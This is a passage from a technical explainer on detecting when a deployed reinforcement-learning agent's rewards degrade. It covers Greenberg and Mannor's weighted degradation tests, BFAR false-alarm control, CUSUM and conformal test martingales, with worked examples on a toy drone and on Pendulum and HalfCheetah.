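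That counter was designed with knowledge of the fault, but the meta-review's checks require less knowledge and also work very well. Over 20 steps, a healthy drone chooses clockwise about twice, while a drone with the navigation fault chooses it about 18 times. Raising an alarm at ten or more clockwise choices keeps the false alarm and miss rates each below 1 in 100,000. The total reward over 20 steps averages 21.8 for a healthy drone (standard deviation 1.4), 37.6 for one with the navigation fault, and 41.8 for one with the engine fault.

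Reacher's faults also obviously affect the raw rewards. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the task, lists a limit of 50 steps per episode, so an average return of −4 per episode is −0.08 per step. The smallest reward change lowers this to −0.58, and a full episode would then earn about −29. The policy changes also affect the reward directly, because it penalizes large commands. Noise of 0.9, clipped to the permitted range, adds nearly 1 per step to the sum of squared commands. Even with the penalty's weight of 0.1 in the Farama Foundation's current version, this would more than double the average loss per step.

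Research on other signals also suggests trying simple statistics first. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) used only two, the average over an episode and a measure of similarity to a summary of the training data. Their detector matched or beat more elaborate ones on standard tests of changed dynamics, with about 600 times less computation and an average accuracy gain of about 5 percentage points over strong baselines. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* likewise found no benefit from comparing forward and backward models of the agent's movements, because the forward model alone detected changes sooner. That experiment concerned movements rather than accumulated rewards, so it is weak evidence about the reverse return, but it shows why a new score needs to be compared with a simpler version.

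The toy drone is an unusually easy case for the simple checks. It has only a few possible rewards, so the engine fault immediately produces rewards that are impossible in normal operation. In a task with continuously varying rewards, an engine that consumed 5% more than normal would produce none. The drone's policy is also the same at every location, which makes its rewards independent and its normal average constant. In a task like Pendulum, a plain average could raise an alarm just because the agent started in a difficult position. But engineers can correct for this without using returns, by subtracting the normal reward for each state and monitoring what is left.

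### What a fuller test would report

More recent benchmarks measure much of what the 2020 experiments left out. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight detectors on nine kinds of change in LunarLander, a simulated landing task, and reports AUROC, false alarm rates at a chosen threshold and detection delay. One of the detectors is CUSUM, which can run on the difference between observed and expected rewards.

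The experiments compare scores after a change with scores from unchanged runs at the same time steps. Otherwise, a score that naturally rises during an episode would appear to detect a change made halfway through. Matching the time steps matters less for the drone, which soon settles into a steady routine, but it would matter in any task where the normal score drifts.

Mittag and colleagues also distinguish changes that can be added to a finished recording from those that require a new run. The drone's engine fault can be added afterward because the drone's policy is frozen and does not respond to the extra consumption. The navigation fault alters where the drone goes, so measuring its effects requires a new flight. No detector in their comparison did well in every case. Several easily detected corrupted observations, but delayed observations and some changes in how actions affect the environment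 remained difficult to detect.

Another problem is that researchers can tune their detectors to a fixed set of published faults. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* recommends holding back whole families of faults for the final test. It also notes that operators can learn to ignore a monitor that often raises false alarms. For the drone, a fair test might include a 5% increase in consumption, a fault at only one location and a gradual drift in the policy.

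### When a return is still useful

The reverse return is most useful when the owner checks rarely and the device can store very little. A running total since the last check would also need only constant memory, but the older data would make a recent fault harder to detect. After 10,000 healthy steps, the drone's total consumption has a standard deviation of about 32, so 20 steps with the engine fault, which add about 20 units, would go unnoticed. By contrast, the battery used since the last charge covers only the current trip, most of which may have happened after the fault began.

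The bit and the counter described above need as little memory as a reverse return and detect these two faults better, but someone has to decide in advance what to count and install the code on the device. Engineers can sometimes read a reverse return from existing equipment, such as a battery gauge, and it responds to any fault that changes the accumulated amount enough. It also suits an agent with many quantities to track, such as energy, distance and time, because engineers can learn the normal distribution of each from one set of old recordings, even for policies that have never been deployed.

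These advantages mostly disappear when the monitor receives every reward. It can then use the rewards directly, although a plain average is a poor choice when some steps are much noisier than others or neighbouring rewards are correlated.

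## Weighting the rewards within an episode

When an agent's work divides into episodes, the time step can partly replace the state. In Pendulum, a trained agent has usually swung the rod upright by the middle of an episode, so the time step alone gives a fair idea of which reward is normal. Greenberg and Mannor used this in *Drift Detection in Episodic Data* (2020) and in their 2021 paper to build tests that need only the rewards and their order. The tests average recent rewards, giving more weight to steps at which normal rewards vary little.

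### One vector per episode

Greenberg and Mannor treat the T rewards of an episode as a vector, X = (X₁, …, X_T), and estimate its mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ from the reference episodes. The mean vector contains the average reward at each step. The diagonal of the T-by-T covariance matrix contains the variance of the reward at each step. The other entries contain the covariance between the rewards at two different steps, which is positive if those rewards tend to be high or low together.

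The tests need the full table because the correlation between two HalfCheetah rewards depends on when they occur as well as on how far apart they are. A standard time-series model with one correlation for each gap would not capture this dependence on timing.

Rewards within an episode can therefore depend on one another in any way. The episodes must be independent and follow the same distribution, and the reference episodes must be valid. Greenberg lists these as the two main assumptions in a summary of the work. Independence is reasonable for a simulator that draws a new random start each time, but more doubtful for a delivery robot whose trips on a given morning all take place in the same rain. The shared rain would make a run of poor trips look more significant than it is. The episodes must also have equal length, so that step 50 is the same point in each.

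### The uniform degradation test

Suppose a fault lowers every reward by the same amount ε, as a new fixed cost per step would. Suppose also that the rewards follow a multivariate normal distribution, which extends the bell curve to several correlated quantities. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for one episode x, faulty against healthy, is then

log [f₁(x) / f₀(x)] = −ε 1ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) − ½ ε² 1ᵀΣ⁻¹1

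Here the bold-looking 1 in 1ᵀ stands for a vector of T ones, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The last term is the same whatever the rewards were. The first term depends on them only through a weighted sum:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_T x_T, where w = Σ⁻¹1

The weight for each step is the sum of that step's row in the inverse covariance matrix. The uniform degradation test adds up s over recent episodes and raises an alarm if the total is below a threshold. The monitor sets this threshold by resampling whole reference episodes.

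The likelihood ratio is the most powerful basis for a test, and it always rises as s falls, so the weighted sum is optimal under these assumptions. The weights don't depend on the size of the drop, so engineers don't have to guess it in advance.

For uncorrelated rewards, each weight is one divided by the variance of the reward at that step. Correlation can make a weight negative. For example, if an episode has two steps whose rewards have variances of 1 and 100 and a correlation of 0.5, the weights are in the ratio 95 to −4. A low second reward suggests that the whole episode went badly by chance, so a low first reward is weaker evidence of a change, and the negative weight partly discounts it.

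Greenberg and Mannor's test also handles unfinished episodes by inverting only the part of Σ that covers the steps so far. A severe fault can therefore set off an alarm before the first faulty episode ends.

Real rewards are seldom normally distributed, and they clearly are not in any of the three tasks. The test may then no longer be optimal, but a weaker guarantee remains. Over many episodes, the sum of s approaches a normal distribution by the central limit theorem, and the test has at least as much power against a uniform drop as a test with any other fixed weights, including the equal weights of the plain mean.

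The guarantee doesn't cover short windows of a few episodes, or tests that use something other than a weighted sum. Such tests can be much better at detecting changes like the drone's engine fault, because a single impossible reward proves that something has changed, while a sum would hide it among the other rewards.

### The gain over a plain average

Over K episodes, a uniform drop of ε moves the plain mean by ε√K · T/√(1ᵀΣ1) of its standard deviations. It moves the weighted sum by ε√K · √(1ᵀΣ⁻¹1) of its own. The square of the ratio between them is the power gain:

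G² = (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)(1ᵀΣ1) / T²

The plain mean therefore needs G² times as many episodes to detect a given drop.

Consider the two-step episode again, with variances of 1 and 100 but no correlation. The entries of Σ add up to 101 and those of Σ⁻¹ to 1.01, so G² = 1.01 × 101 / 4, or about 25.5. If both rewards fall by 1, a one-sided test with 5% false alarms and 90% power needs 217 episodes with the plain mean and 9 with the weighted sum. (These figures, like those in the next table, assume normal rewards.)

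A monitor that ignored the noisy second reward would also need only 9 episodes. Adding that reward at full weight makes the test far worse than leaving it out, but adding it with a weight of 0.01 helps very slightly.

The gain grows quickly with the difference in variance. G² for a two-step episode would be about 25,000 at Pendulum's most extreme variance ratio, 100,000 to 1. The gain for a whole Pendulum episode will differ, because the episode has many steps of each kind and strong correlations, but the two-step case explains how a weighted test can beat a plain average by orders of magnitude.

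Greenberg and Mannor also rewrite G² as one plus a weighted sum of squared differences between the eigenvalues of Σ, which are the variances of certain uncorrelated combinations of the rewards. They conclude that the gain increases as the eigenvalues become more unequal. This is a good general guide, but their proof assumes that every weight in the sum is positive. Some can be zero, so correlation alone does not guarantee a gain. For example, two rewards with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5, yet the test weights them equally and G² is 1.

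### The partial and mixed tests

Many faults lower the rewards only at some steps. In HalfCheetah, some changes to gravity, mass and control cost lowered the rewards fairly evenly across the episode, while others lowered them mostly during certain periods.

The partial degradation test assumes that a fault lowers a share p of the steps by ε and leaves the rest alone, without specifying which steps. It works as follows:

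1. Subtract the normal mean μ from the observed rewards and multiply the result by Σ⁻¹. This gives one number per step.
2. Add up these numbers over recent episodes, separately for each step.
3. Keep the lowest share p of the totals and add them together.
4. Raise an alarm if the sum is below the threshold.

With p = 1, this is the uniform test. Greenberg and Mannor use p = 0.9, which discards the most favourable tenth of the steps. For normal rewards, they prove that the gap between the test's power and the best possible power shrinks in proportion to ε. The approximation therefore matters mainly for large drops, which any reasonable test should detect.

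Hotelling's test, a standard method included for comparison, checks for a shift of the mean vector in any direction, so it has less power than the uniform test when the shift is a uniform drop. With 40 rewards per episode and a known covariance, it needs about four times as many episodes. It still outperforms the plain mean whenever G² is well above four.

The mixed degradation test runs several tests in parallel and uses the smallest p-value as its statistic. The main text of the 2021 paper lists its components as the plain mean, Hotelling's test and the partial test. The appendix lists only the plain mean and the partial test, as the 2020 version does. The difference matters for reproducing the results because each added component makes the threshold stricter for the others, and because Hotelling's test also responds to improvements.

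The table compares the tests on the two-step episode. It gives the number of episodes each test needs for 90% power with 5% false alarms, both for a uniform drop and for a fault that slightly raises the steady reward while greatly lowering the noisy one. The partial test here keeps one of the two steps, and the mixed test combines the plain mean with the partial test.

| Test | Both rewards fall by 1 | First reward rises by 0.3, second falls by 20 |
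|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 217 | 3 |
| Uniform | 9 | Never |
| Partial | 9 | 79 |
| Hotelling | 13 | 4 |
| Mixed | 11 | 3 |

For the second fault, the weighted sum changes by 0.3 − 0.01 × 20 = +0.1 per episode, so the uniform test registers an improvement. Its chance of an alarm falls below 5% and keeps falling as more episodes arrive. The partial test can drop the misleading first step, but it still takes a long time because its threshold has to allow for normal variation in that step's total, which is ten times the variation in the second step's. The mixed test needs two extra episodes on the first fault but performs well on both.

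### Experiments on three control tasks

Greenberg and Mannor trained one agent for each of three simulated tasks with A2C, a standard learning algorithm, and then froze the agents. The tasks were Pendulum, HalfCheetah, and Humanoid, in which a human figure has to walk without falling.

| | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Reference episodes | 3,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
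| Intervals per episode | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Episodes per test run | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Look-back windows, in episodes | 3 and 30 | 5 and 50 | 3 and 30 |
| Changes | Control cost, action noise, rod length, rod mass | Control cost, mass, gravity | Control cost, leg size |

They recorded 100 blocks of episodes for each change, and 100 more with no change. Before testing, they averaged the consecutive rewards within each interval, which reduced a HalfCheetah episode from 1,000 numbers to 40. They placed each block after a random sample of normal episodes, as if the change had happened while the agent was running. After every interval, the monitor ran one test for each look-back window.

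The short window detects large changes quickly, while the long window can detect smaller ones. Five episodes after a change, the short HalfCheetah window contains only changed episodes, but 90% of the episodes in the long window are still from before the change. Measured in standard deviations, the shift is then about three times as large in the short window. After 50 episodes, it is about three times as large in the long window. In the experiments, the short window quickly detected a 30% rise in control cost, but only the long window detected a 10% rise.

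With no change, all the tests raised false alarms in about 5% of runs, as intended. For most of the changes, the weighted tests had more power than the plain mean, CUSUM and Hotelling's test, often by a wide margin. The weighted tests detected every increase in control cost in all three tasks, and all the added action noise in Pendulum, in 100 runs out of 100, usually within a few episodes. That result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 97%. The plain mean and CUSUM had very low detection rates on these changes.

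Greenberg and Mannor present most of the remaining rates and delays as curves. In the slides for their conference talk, *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic RL* (2021), they highlight one point, a 40% chance that the mixed test detects a change within 10,000 steps, or ten episodes. This figure must be for HalfCheetah, since the runs in the other two tasks lasted only 6,000 steps, and it probably refers to the 10% rise in control cost. The delay is long compared with the other results, but the change is small.

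The plain mean did worst in Pendulum, where it did not detect an increase in control cost even when the cost reached 300% of its original value. The control cost is 0.001 times the squared torque, and the torque can't exceed 2, so tripling the cost lowers the reward by at most 0.008 per step, or 1.6 over an entire episode. A rod that hangs straight down for one extra step lowers the total by 9.9, so a lucky or unlucky starting position affects the total far more than the increased control cost does. The weighted tests rely almost entirely on the steps after the agent has balanced the rod, when the normal rewards barely vary and even a tiny extra cost stands out.

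In HalfCheetah, the steadiest rewards come at the start of the episode. For some changes, the plain mean, CUSUM and Hotelling's test did better with the first 100 steps of one episode than with all 1,000. Greenberg notes that these tests sometimes failed to recover the loss even after many more episodes. Similarly, in the two-step example, a plain average that includes the noisy reward needs 217 episodes, while the steady reward alone needs 9. Greenberg and Mannor partly protected CUSUM by dividing each reward by its normal standard deviation first, but this gives the noisy reward in the example a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.01 and ignores correlation. The weighted tests generally improved with more data.

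These are strong results, and Greenberg and Mannor published their code. But they trained only one agent per task, and the weights depend on the agent. An agent that balanced the rod less steadily would have noisier rewards late in the episode and would gain less from the weighting. No one seems to have independently replicated or directly extended the three tests since.

### When the weights mislead

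Greenberg and Mannor also changed the length of the rod in Pendulum. With a longer rod, rewards fell at some steps but rose slightly at the heavily weighted ones. This is the same pattern as the second fault in the two-step table, and the uniform test failed in the same way. The pattern probably arises because a given torque moves a longer rod less, so the swing up takes longer, but the rod also topples more slowly and is easier to hold upright.

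The partial test did not solve the problem in Pendulum, because dropping a tenth of the steps leaves many others with enormous weights. It did better in HalfCheetah with increased gravity, where the weights are less extreme. Only the mixed test gave at least reasonable results for every change in the three tasks, largely because it includes the plain mean. It is therefore a better choice than the uniform test for an operator who can't predict the faults, despite the uniform test's proof of optimality.

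A shorter rod had the opposite effect. The average reward over the whole episode went up, but the heavily weighted rewards went down, and the weighted tests raised an alarm. Greenberg and Mannor count this sensitivity as an advantage because it can reveal a slight change before it grows and does damage.

Whether the alarm is useful depends on what the operator wants to know. The tests' stated purpose is to detect lower rewards, and by that standard the alarm is wrong, because the agent is earning more than before. In the two-step episode, a fault that lowers the steady reward by 0.5 and raises the noisy one by 5 increases the total by 4.5 per episode, yet the uniform test detects "degradation" with 90% power after 43 episodes. If the total reward measures everything that matters, stopping a machine because of this alarm would be a mistake.

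On the other hand, the rod has changed, and the agent is balancing it slightly worse than before. For a machine that spends most of its time balancing and rarely has to swing up, the later rewards predict future performance better than the episode's total does. The alarm would also be useful if a shrinking rod were an early sign that a part was about to break.

In practice, the monitor should report the plain mean next to the weighted sum. If both are low, the agent is doing worse. If the weighted sum is low but the mean is normal or high, something has changed and should be inspected, but there is no reason yet to take the agent out of service. The mixed test already calculates both p-values, so it could show the operator which one caused the alarm without extra computation.

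### How many reference episodes are enough

Good weights require an accurate estimate of the covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data when the matrix is large. With all 1,000 rewards from each HalfCheetah episode, the estimated matrix has no inverse unless there are at least 1,001 reference episodes. Averaging the rewards over intervals of 25 steps reduces the number of distinct entries from about 500,000 to 820, but the test then weights all the steps in an interval equally and can run only once per interval.

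Greenberg and Mannor repeated some of their HalfCheetah tests with between 100 and 10,000 reference episodes:

- With 100, the test already gave the largest weights to the right steps, at the start of the episode, but some later weights were noisy.
- With 300, the false alarm rate was reliable.
- With 3,000, the results were hardly distinguishable from those with 10,000.

Power was similar for all sizes in the two changes they tried, a 30% rise in control cost and a 10% fall in gravity.

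In theory, the loss from using only 100 reference episodes should have been larger than this. For normally distributed rewards, weights estimated from N reference episodes with T intervals keep on average (N − T + 1)/N of the optimal test's efficiency. With 40 intervals, that is 61% for 100 reference episodes, 87% for 300 and 99% for 3,000. At 61%, the monitor needs about 1.6 times as many episodes to detect a small drop. Two changes are too few to rule out such a loss, especially if the tests detected them easily. So 300 reference episodes is a sensible minimum for a task like HalfCheetah, and a few thousand is better if they are easy to record.

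If engineers have fewer recordings, they can use longer intervals or set the correlations between distant steps to zero. Setting them to zero is risky in HalfCheetah, where correlations last for hundreds of steps. Monitoring several signals at once requires even more recordings. Engineers can run the same tests on reward, energy use and speed together by joining the three series into one vector, but that vector is three times as long and has about nine times as many covariances to estimate.

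## Keeping false alarms rare under continuous monitoring

A HalfCheetah monitor that tests the rewards after each of an episode's 40 intervals, with two look-back windows, computes 4,000 p-values in 50 episodes. If it raised an alarm whenever a p-value fell below 5%, it would almost always raise at least one false alarm in those episodes.

If k tests are independent and each has a false alarm probability of α, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ. At the 5% level, this is 64% for twenty tests and 99.4% for a hundred. Tests that share data are correlated, so this chance grows more slowly. For example, if the data are normally distributed and the average of all data so far is tested after each of twenty equal batches, the chance is about 25%. It still approaches 100% if monitoring never ends.

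In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated streams of up to 1,000 zeros and ones and computed a standard lower confidence bound for the mean, with a 10% error rate. The bound was wrong in about 10% of streams when they checked it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. But when they recomputed it as the data arrived, the share of streams in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

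The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. For the HalfCheetah monitor, each test would then need a p-value below 0.00125%. This keeps the chance of a false alarm during a run at or below 5% however the tests are related, but the chance only reaches 5% if no two tests ever raise a false alarm in the same run. Tests on overlapping windows usually raise false alarms together, so the true rate is far below 5% and the monitor loses power unnecessarily.

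### CUSUM and correlated rewards

CUSUM was designed for repeated use. To look for a drop in rewards, it works as follows:

1. Measure how far the new reward is below its normal mean, in standard deviations.
2. Subtract an allowance k, usually half the size of the drop to be detected.
3. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it becomes negative.
4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold h.

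Suppose k is 0.5 and six rewards are 0.2, 1.3, 0.9, −0.1, 1.8 and 1.6 standard deviations below normal. After each reward, the total is 0, 0.8, 1.2, 0.6, 1.9 and 3.0. None of these rewards is unusual alone, but together they bring the total more than halfway to a typical threshold of 5.

For independent, normally distributed rewards, that threshold gives a false alarm about once every 930 rewards and detects a drop of one standard deviation after about ten. Lowering it to 4 gives a false alarm about once every 340 rewards and shortens the delay to about eight rewards.

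These figures don't hold when moves are correlated. The drone's clockwise counter, a simple form of CUSUM, gives a false alarm about once in 83,000 moves if the healthy drone chooses each direction independently. If the drone still goes clockwise on a tenth of its moves, but half of all clockwise moves are followed by another, neighbouring moves have a correlation of 0.44 and the same counter gives a false alarm about once in 290 moves. The average behaviour is the same, but the clockwise moves now come in runs, which the counter detects.

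Statisticians have adapted CUSUM to simple correlations, such as when each reward depends only on the one before. Greenberg and Mannor point out that HalfCheetah's correlations are too complicated for these methods. They instead set the threshold by simulating the monitor on data from normal operation, which works for any test statistic, including CUSUM.

### BFAR: simulating the monitor on normal episodes

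They call the method BFAR, for "bootstrap for false alarm rate control". A bootstrap estimates how much a result varies by recomputing it on random resamples of the data. BFAR has four steps:

1. Draw whole episodes at random from the reference data, with replacement, and join them into one long recording. For HalfCheetah this takes 100 episodes: 50 to fill the longer look-back window and 50 to monitor.
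2. Run the monitor over the recording and compute a p-value at every test point, for each window and each test statistic.
3. Keep the smallest p-value of the run.
4. Repeat many times, and set the alarm threshold at the 5% quantile of these smallest p-values.

A run contains a false alarm exactly when its smallest p-value is below the threshold, so 5% of the simulated runs contain one. Because BFAR resamples whole episodes, it preserves the correlations within each episode. BFAR also accounts for the overlap between tests, which the Bonferroni correction can't do, so an operator can add a second window or another statistic without working out how it relates to the others. Each addition does make the threshold stricter for all the tests.

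The threshold is the same at every test point. Clinical trials often use a strict threshold for early tests and a looser one for the final one, when most of the data have been collected. A monitor has no planned final test, so a constant threshold makes more sense.

Each test's p-value also comes from a bootstrap, and with B resamples it can't be lower than 1/(B + 1). If more than 5% of the simulated runs reach this minimum, the threshold equals the minimum and the monitor can never raise an alarm. Greenberg and Mannor's program checks for this and stops with a warning. To avoid this with 4,000 independent tests, B would have to be about 78,000, but overlapping tests need fewer resamples.

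In the BFAR experiments, the target false alarm rate was 5% per 50 episodes for HalfCheetah and 5% per 30 episodes for Pendulum and Humanoid, and the measured rates on fresh normal episodes were close to this target. Each rate came from 100 runs, so five false alarms would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 2% and 11%. The results are good evidence that BFAR prevents repeated testing from greatly inflating the false alarm rate, but 100 runs are too few to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 8%.

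BFAR took about 30 minutes per task and test statistic on a single processor core, but it only has to run once, before deployment. Monitoring was much faster, with all six tests together taking 10 minutes to process thousands of episodes.

The false-alarm guarantee covers a fixed number of episodes. A rate of 5% per 50 episodes means roughly one false alarm per 1,000 episodes on average. The chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 episodes is about 64%, the same as for twenty independent tests at the 5% level. Engineers can simulate longer runs to get a stricter threshold, but they have to choose the length in advance.

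### Betting against normality

Conformal test martingales limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. They track the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and repeatedly bets that something has changed. The odds are fair if nothing has changed, so large winnings are evidence of a change.

The bets are on ranks. When a new observation arrives, the monitor adds it to the pool of earlier ones and computes

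p = (number higher + u × number equal) / (size of the pool)

where the new observation counts as equal to itself and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. This p-value is small if the new observation is unusually high. (To look for low values, count from the other end.) If the observations are exchangeable, so that every ordering is equally likely, each p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that successive p-values are then independent, even though the monitor keeps reusing the same pool.

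A simple bet multiplies the wealth by

f(p) = (1 − λp) / (1 − λ/2)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the monitor risks. With λ = 0.8, the multiplier is 1.67 for p = 0 and 0.33 for p = 1. Its average over all values of p is 1, so the expected wealth after a fair bet equals the wealth before it. A quantity with this property is called a martingale.

The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. Under normal conditions, the probability of ever reaching this level is at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality (1939). Suppose many healthy machines each have a monitor that stops betting once its wealth reaches 20. Fair bets keep the monitors' average wealth at 1, and wealth cannot be negative, so if more than 5% of the monitors reached 20, the average would exceed 1.

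### Episodes and trips as the units

The rewards at successive steps of an episode are not exchangeable. In Pendulum, they start low and rise as the agent swings the rod upright, and the reverse order is much less likely. A martingale that bet on individual rewards could learn this pattern and raise an alarm even though the agent was working normally.

Whole episodes are exchangeable if the policy is frozen, the environment is stable and each episode has an independent random start. The monitor can reduce each episode to one number, such as its total reward or the weighted sum from the uniform degradation test, and bet on that number's rank. This gives one p-value per episode, so this monitor can't react mid-episode, as Greenberg and Mannor's can.

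The drone never resets, but each trip from the charger and back is independent of the previous one, so complete trips are exchangeable. A trip takes four successful moves on average. It uses 4.4% of the battery for a healthy drone and 7.6% for one with the navigation fault. Greenberg and Mannor instead suggest treating the whole life of a system that never resets as one episode and using data from other machines of the same type as the reference.

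The table shows a short run with the drone. The pool starts with 99 healthy trips: 18 that used 3, 65 that used 4, 2 that used 6, 12 that used 7 and 2 that used 10. The navigation fault then begins, and the monitor bets with λ = 0.8. u is always one half to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Trip after the fault | Battery used (%) | p-value | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.025 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
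| 2 | 8 | 0.030 | 1.63 | 2.66 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.907 | 0.46 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.034 | 1.62 | 1.97 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.005 | 1.66 | 3.27 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.048 | 1.60 | 5.25 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.052 | 1.60 | 8.38 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.056 | 1.59 | 13.3 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.060 | 1.59 | 21.2 |

The alarm comes after nine trips, or 36 successful moves, while the clockwise counter needs only about six moves. The counter works only if the fault is known, but the simple bet is also weak because it can never multiply the wealth by more than 1.67. A steeper bet, f(p) = 1/(2√p), is also fair and would have raised the alarm on the fifth trip.

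This use of conformal martingales on trips or episodes combines known methods, but nobody seems to have published a test of it on a reinforcement-learning agent. The most similar work is *CURA* (2026), which monitors software agents that operate a computer. One version bets on a p-value at each step and gave false alarms on 9.7% of successful runs, within its limit of 10%. It raised alarms earlier than a version that uses CUSUM but caught fewer failures.

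### When the change comes late

The example also shows two weaknesses of the basic method. The first is that faulty trips join the pool and make later faulty trips look more normal. A trip that uses 8 has a p-value of 0.025 at first but 0.060 by the ninth trip. If the monitor hasn't raised an alarm by the time faulty trips make up much of the pool, it may never do so.

The second weakness is that the monitor's wealth usually shrinks while the drone is healthy. The bets are fair on average, but a few very lucky runs raise that average. In a typical run with λ = 0.8, wealth falls by about 8% per healthy trip, reaching about 1/6,000 of its starting value after 100 trips. After the fault begins, it grows by about 29% per trip if contamination is ignored. At that rate, wealth takes about 12 trips to grow from 1 to 20, compared with about 46 trips to reach 20 if the fault follows 100 healthy trips.

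Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, address both problems. To avoid contamination, they compare each new observation with a fixed reference set, following a method by Shaer and colleagues. This creates a new problem, because the values in the reference set may by chance be a little too high or too low. Normal observations would then have p-values that average slightly above or below 0.5, and a monitor could accumulate wealth by betting on this error.

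Both methods therefore apply a penalty to every bet, based on how far the reference set could plausibly be from the true distribution. With 1,000 reference observations and 95% confidence, a standard formula gives a distance of 0.043. A bet then makes money only if the p-values average more than 0.043 away from 0.5. With 100 reference observations, the distance is 0.136, so the monitor would miss many small changes however long it ran.

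To avoid losing wealth before the change, Liu and colleagues divide the initial wealth of 1 among all possible starting times. The monitor starts betting with each share only when its time comes, so the share that starts just after the change has lost nothing. For a change after 4,000 observations, that share is only about 2.5 millionths, but it grows exponentially once the bets start to win.

In simulations with a shift of one standard deviation, the older method's median delay rose from 24 observations when the change was immediate to 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations. The new method detected 90% of these late changes within 72 observations, while the older one needed 245 to detect the same share. The results were similar for an image classifier that received 8,000 clean images followed by corrupted ones. With 1,000 reference images, the median delay was 51 images for the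 new method and 245 for the older one.

*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) also keeps the reference set fixed but adjusts the probabilities as new values arrive. With 99 reference values, the first new value is equally likely to fall in any of 100 gaps. If it lands in the top gap, the reference set was probably a little too low, and the chance that the next value lands there rises from 1/100 to 2/101. Because these probabilities have an exact formula, the monitor can bet against them directly.

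### Never, or only rarely

Liu and colleagues also prove that any monitor that limits the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm must require stronger evidence over time, so its detection delay must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the time before the change. This holds even if the distributions before and after the change are known exactly.

Methods like CUSUM control only the average time to a false alarm. This keeps their detection delay from depending on when the change happens, but they are certain to raise a false alarm eventually. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure converts a martingale to this weaker guarantee. It starts a new bet with a wealth of 1 at every step and raises an alarm when the combined wealth reaches a threshold c. The average time to a false alarm is then at least c steps.

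Whether to set an average time between false alarms or limit the chance of ever raising one depends on how disruptive a false alarm is. Suppose an operator has 1,000 drones, and each drone's monitor averages 20,000 trips between false alarms. By the time every drone has made 20 trips, the operator should expect about one false alarm in the fleet. If each monitor instead has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the operator should expect no more than 50 from the whole fleet, however long it flies. The first option may be fine if somebody can check a drone in a minute, but not if every alarm grounds the drone for a week.

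### Changes that don't matter

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should ignore harmless changes, so their method raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence that performance has fallen by more than a chosen tolerance, such as five percentage points of accuracy. For an agent, the tolerance could be a drop in return too small to justify stopping the machine. The method requires a bounded measure of performance. One version remains valid if the data drift over time, as long as the observations are independent.

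*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts conformal martingales for the same purpose. It monitors prediction models, such as one that estimates patients' risk of sepsis. If younger patients start to arrive, the inputs have changed but the model may work as well as before. *WATCH* uses a second martingale to detect such changes in the inputs. When it detects one, the main monitor starts giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, and raises an alarm only if the model's errors are still unusual after this correction.

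In one test, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people in a medical survey in a way that did no harm to the predictions. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm and the weighted one did not. They then tested harmful changes on three datasets, with a 1% limit on ever raising a false alarm:

| Average delay, in observations | Medical spending | Bicycle rentals | Superconductors |
|---|---|---|---|
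| WATCH | 116 | 190 | 173 |
| Ordinary conformal martingale | 115 | 192 | 170 |
| Podkopaev and Ramdas's method | 537 | 603 | 803 |
| WATCH with Shiryaev–Roberts | 102 | 156 | 143 |

The weighting barely changed detection speed, so its benefit is fewer false alarms. The last row uses the weaker guarantee, an average of 20,000 observations between false alarms, which made detection only slightly faster.

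None of these datasets involves an agent. In principle, the same idea could help with a delivery robot that starts getting longer routes. Its returns would fall, but weighting past episodes by route length would show whether the lower returns were normal for the new routes.

### When the guarantee fails

Prinster and colleagues corrected their theory after publishing it because their original theorem left out a condition for the weighted p-values to be independent. Under this condition, a new observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. Their experiments met the condition, but the rewards within an episode would not, because the latest reward usually predicts the next one better than an early reward does.

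In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used a conformal martingale to decide when to update a correction to forecasting models. When they tested it on five real data streams, it kept raising alarms. They traced the problem to the scores it monitored, which did not appear exchangeable. The correction was also changing those scores. They recommend testing any such monitor on data without a change before trusting its guarantee.

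This advice also applies to BFAR, which assumes that episodes are independent. That assumption fails for a delivery robot's trips on a rainy morning and for the episodes of a machine that wears a little every day. Engineers can check for such dependence by running the complete monitor on a long recording of normal episodes, kept in their original order and left out of the reference data. If false alarms are much more common than intended, the engineers need to use longer periods, such as whole days, as the units of data, or correct for the weather.

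### Detectors on a learning team

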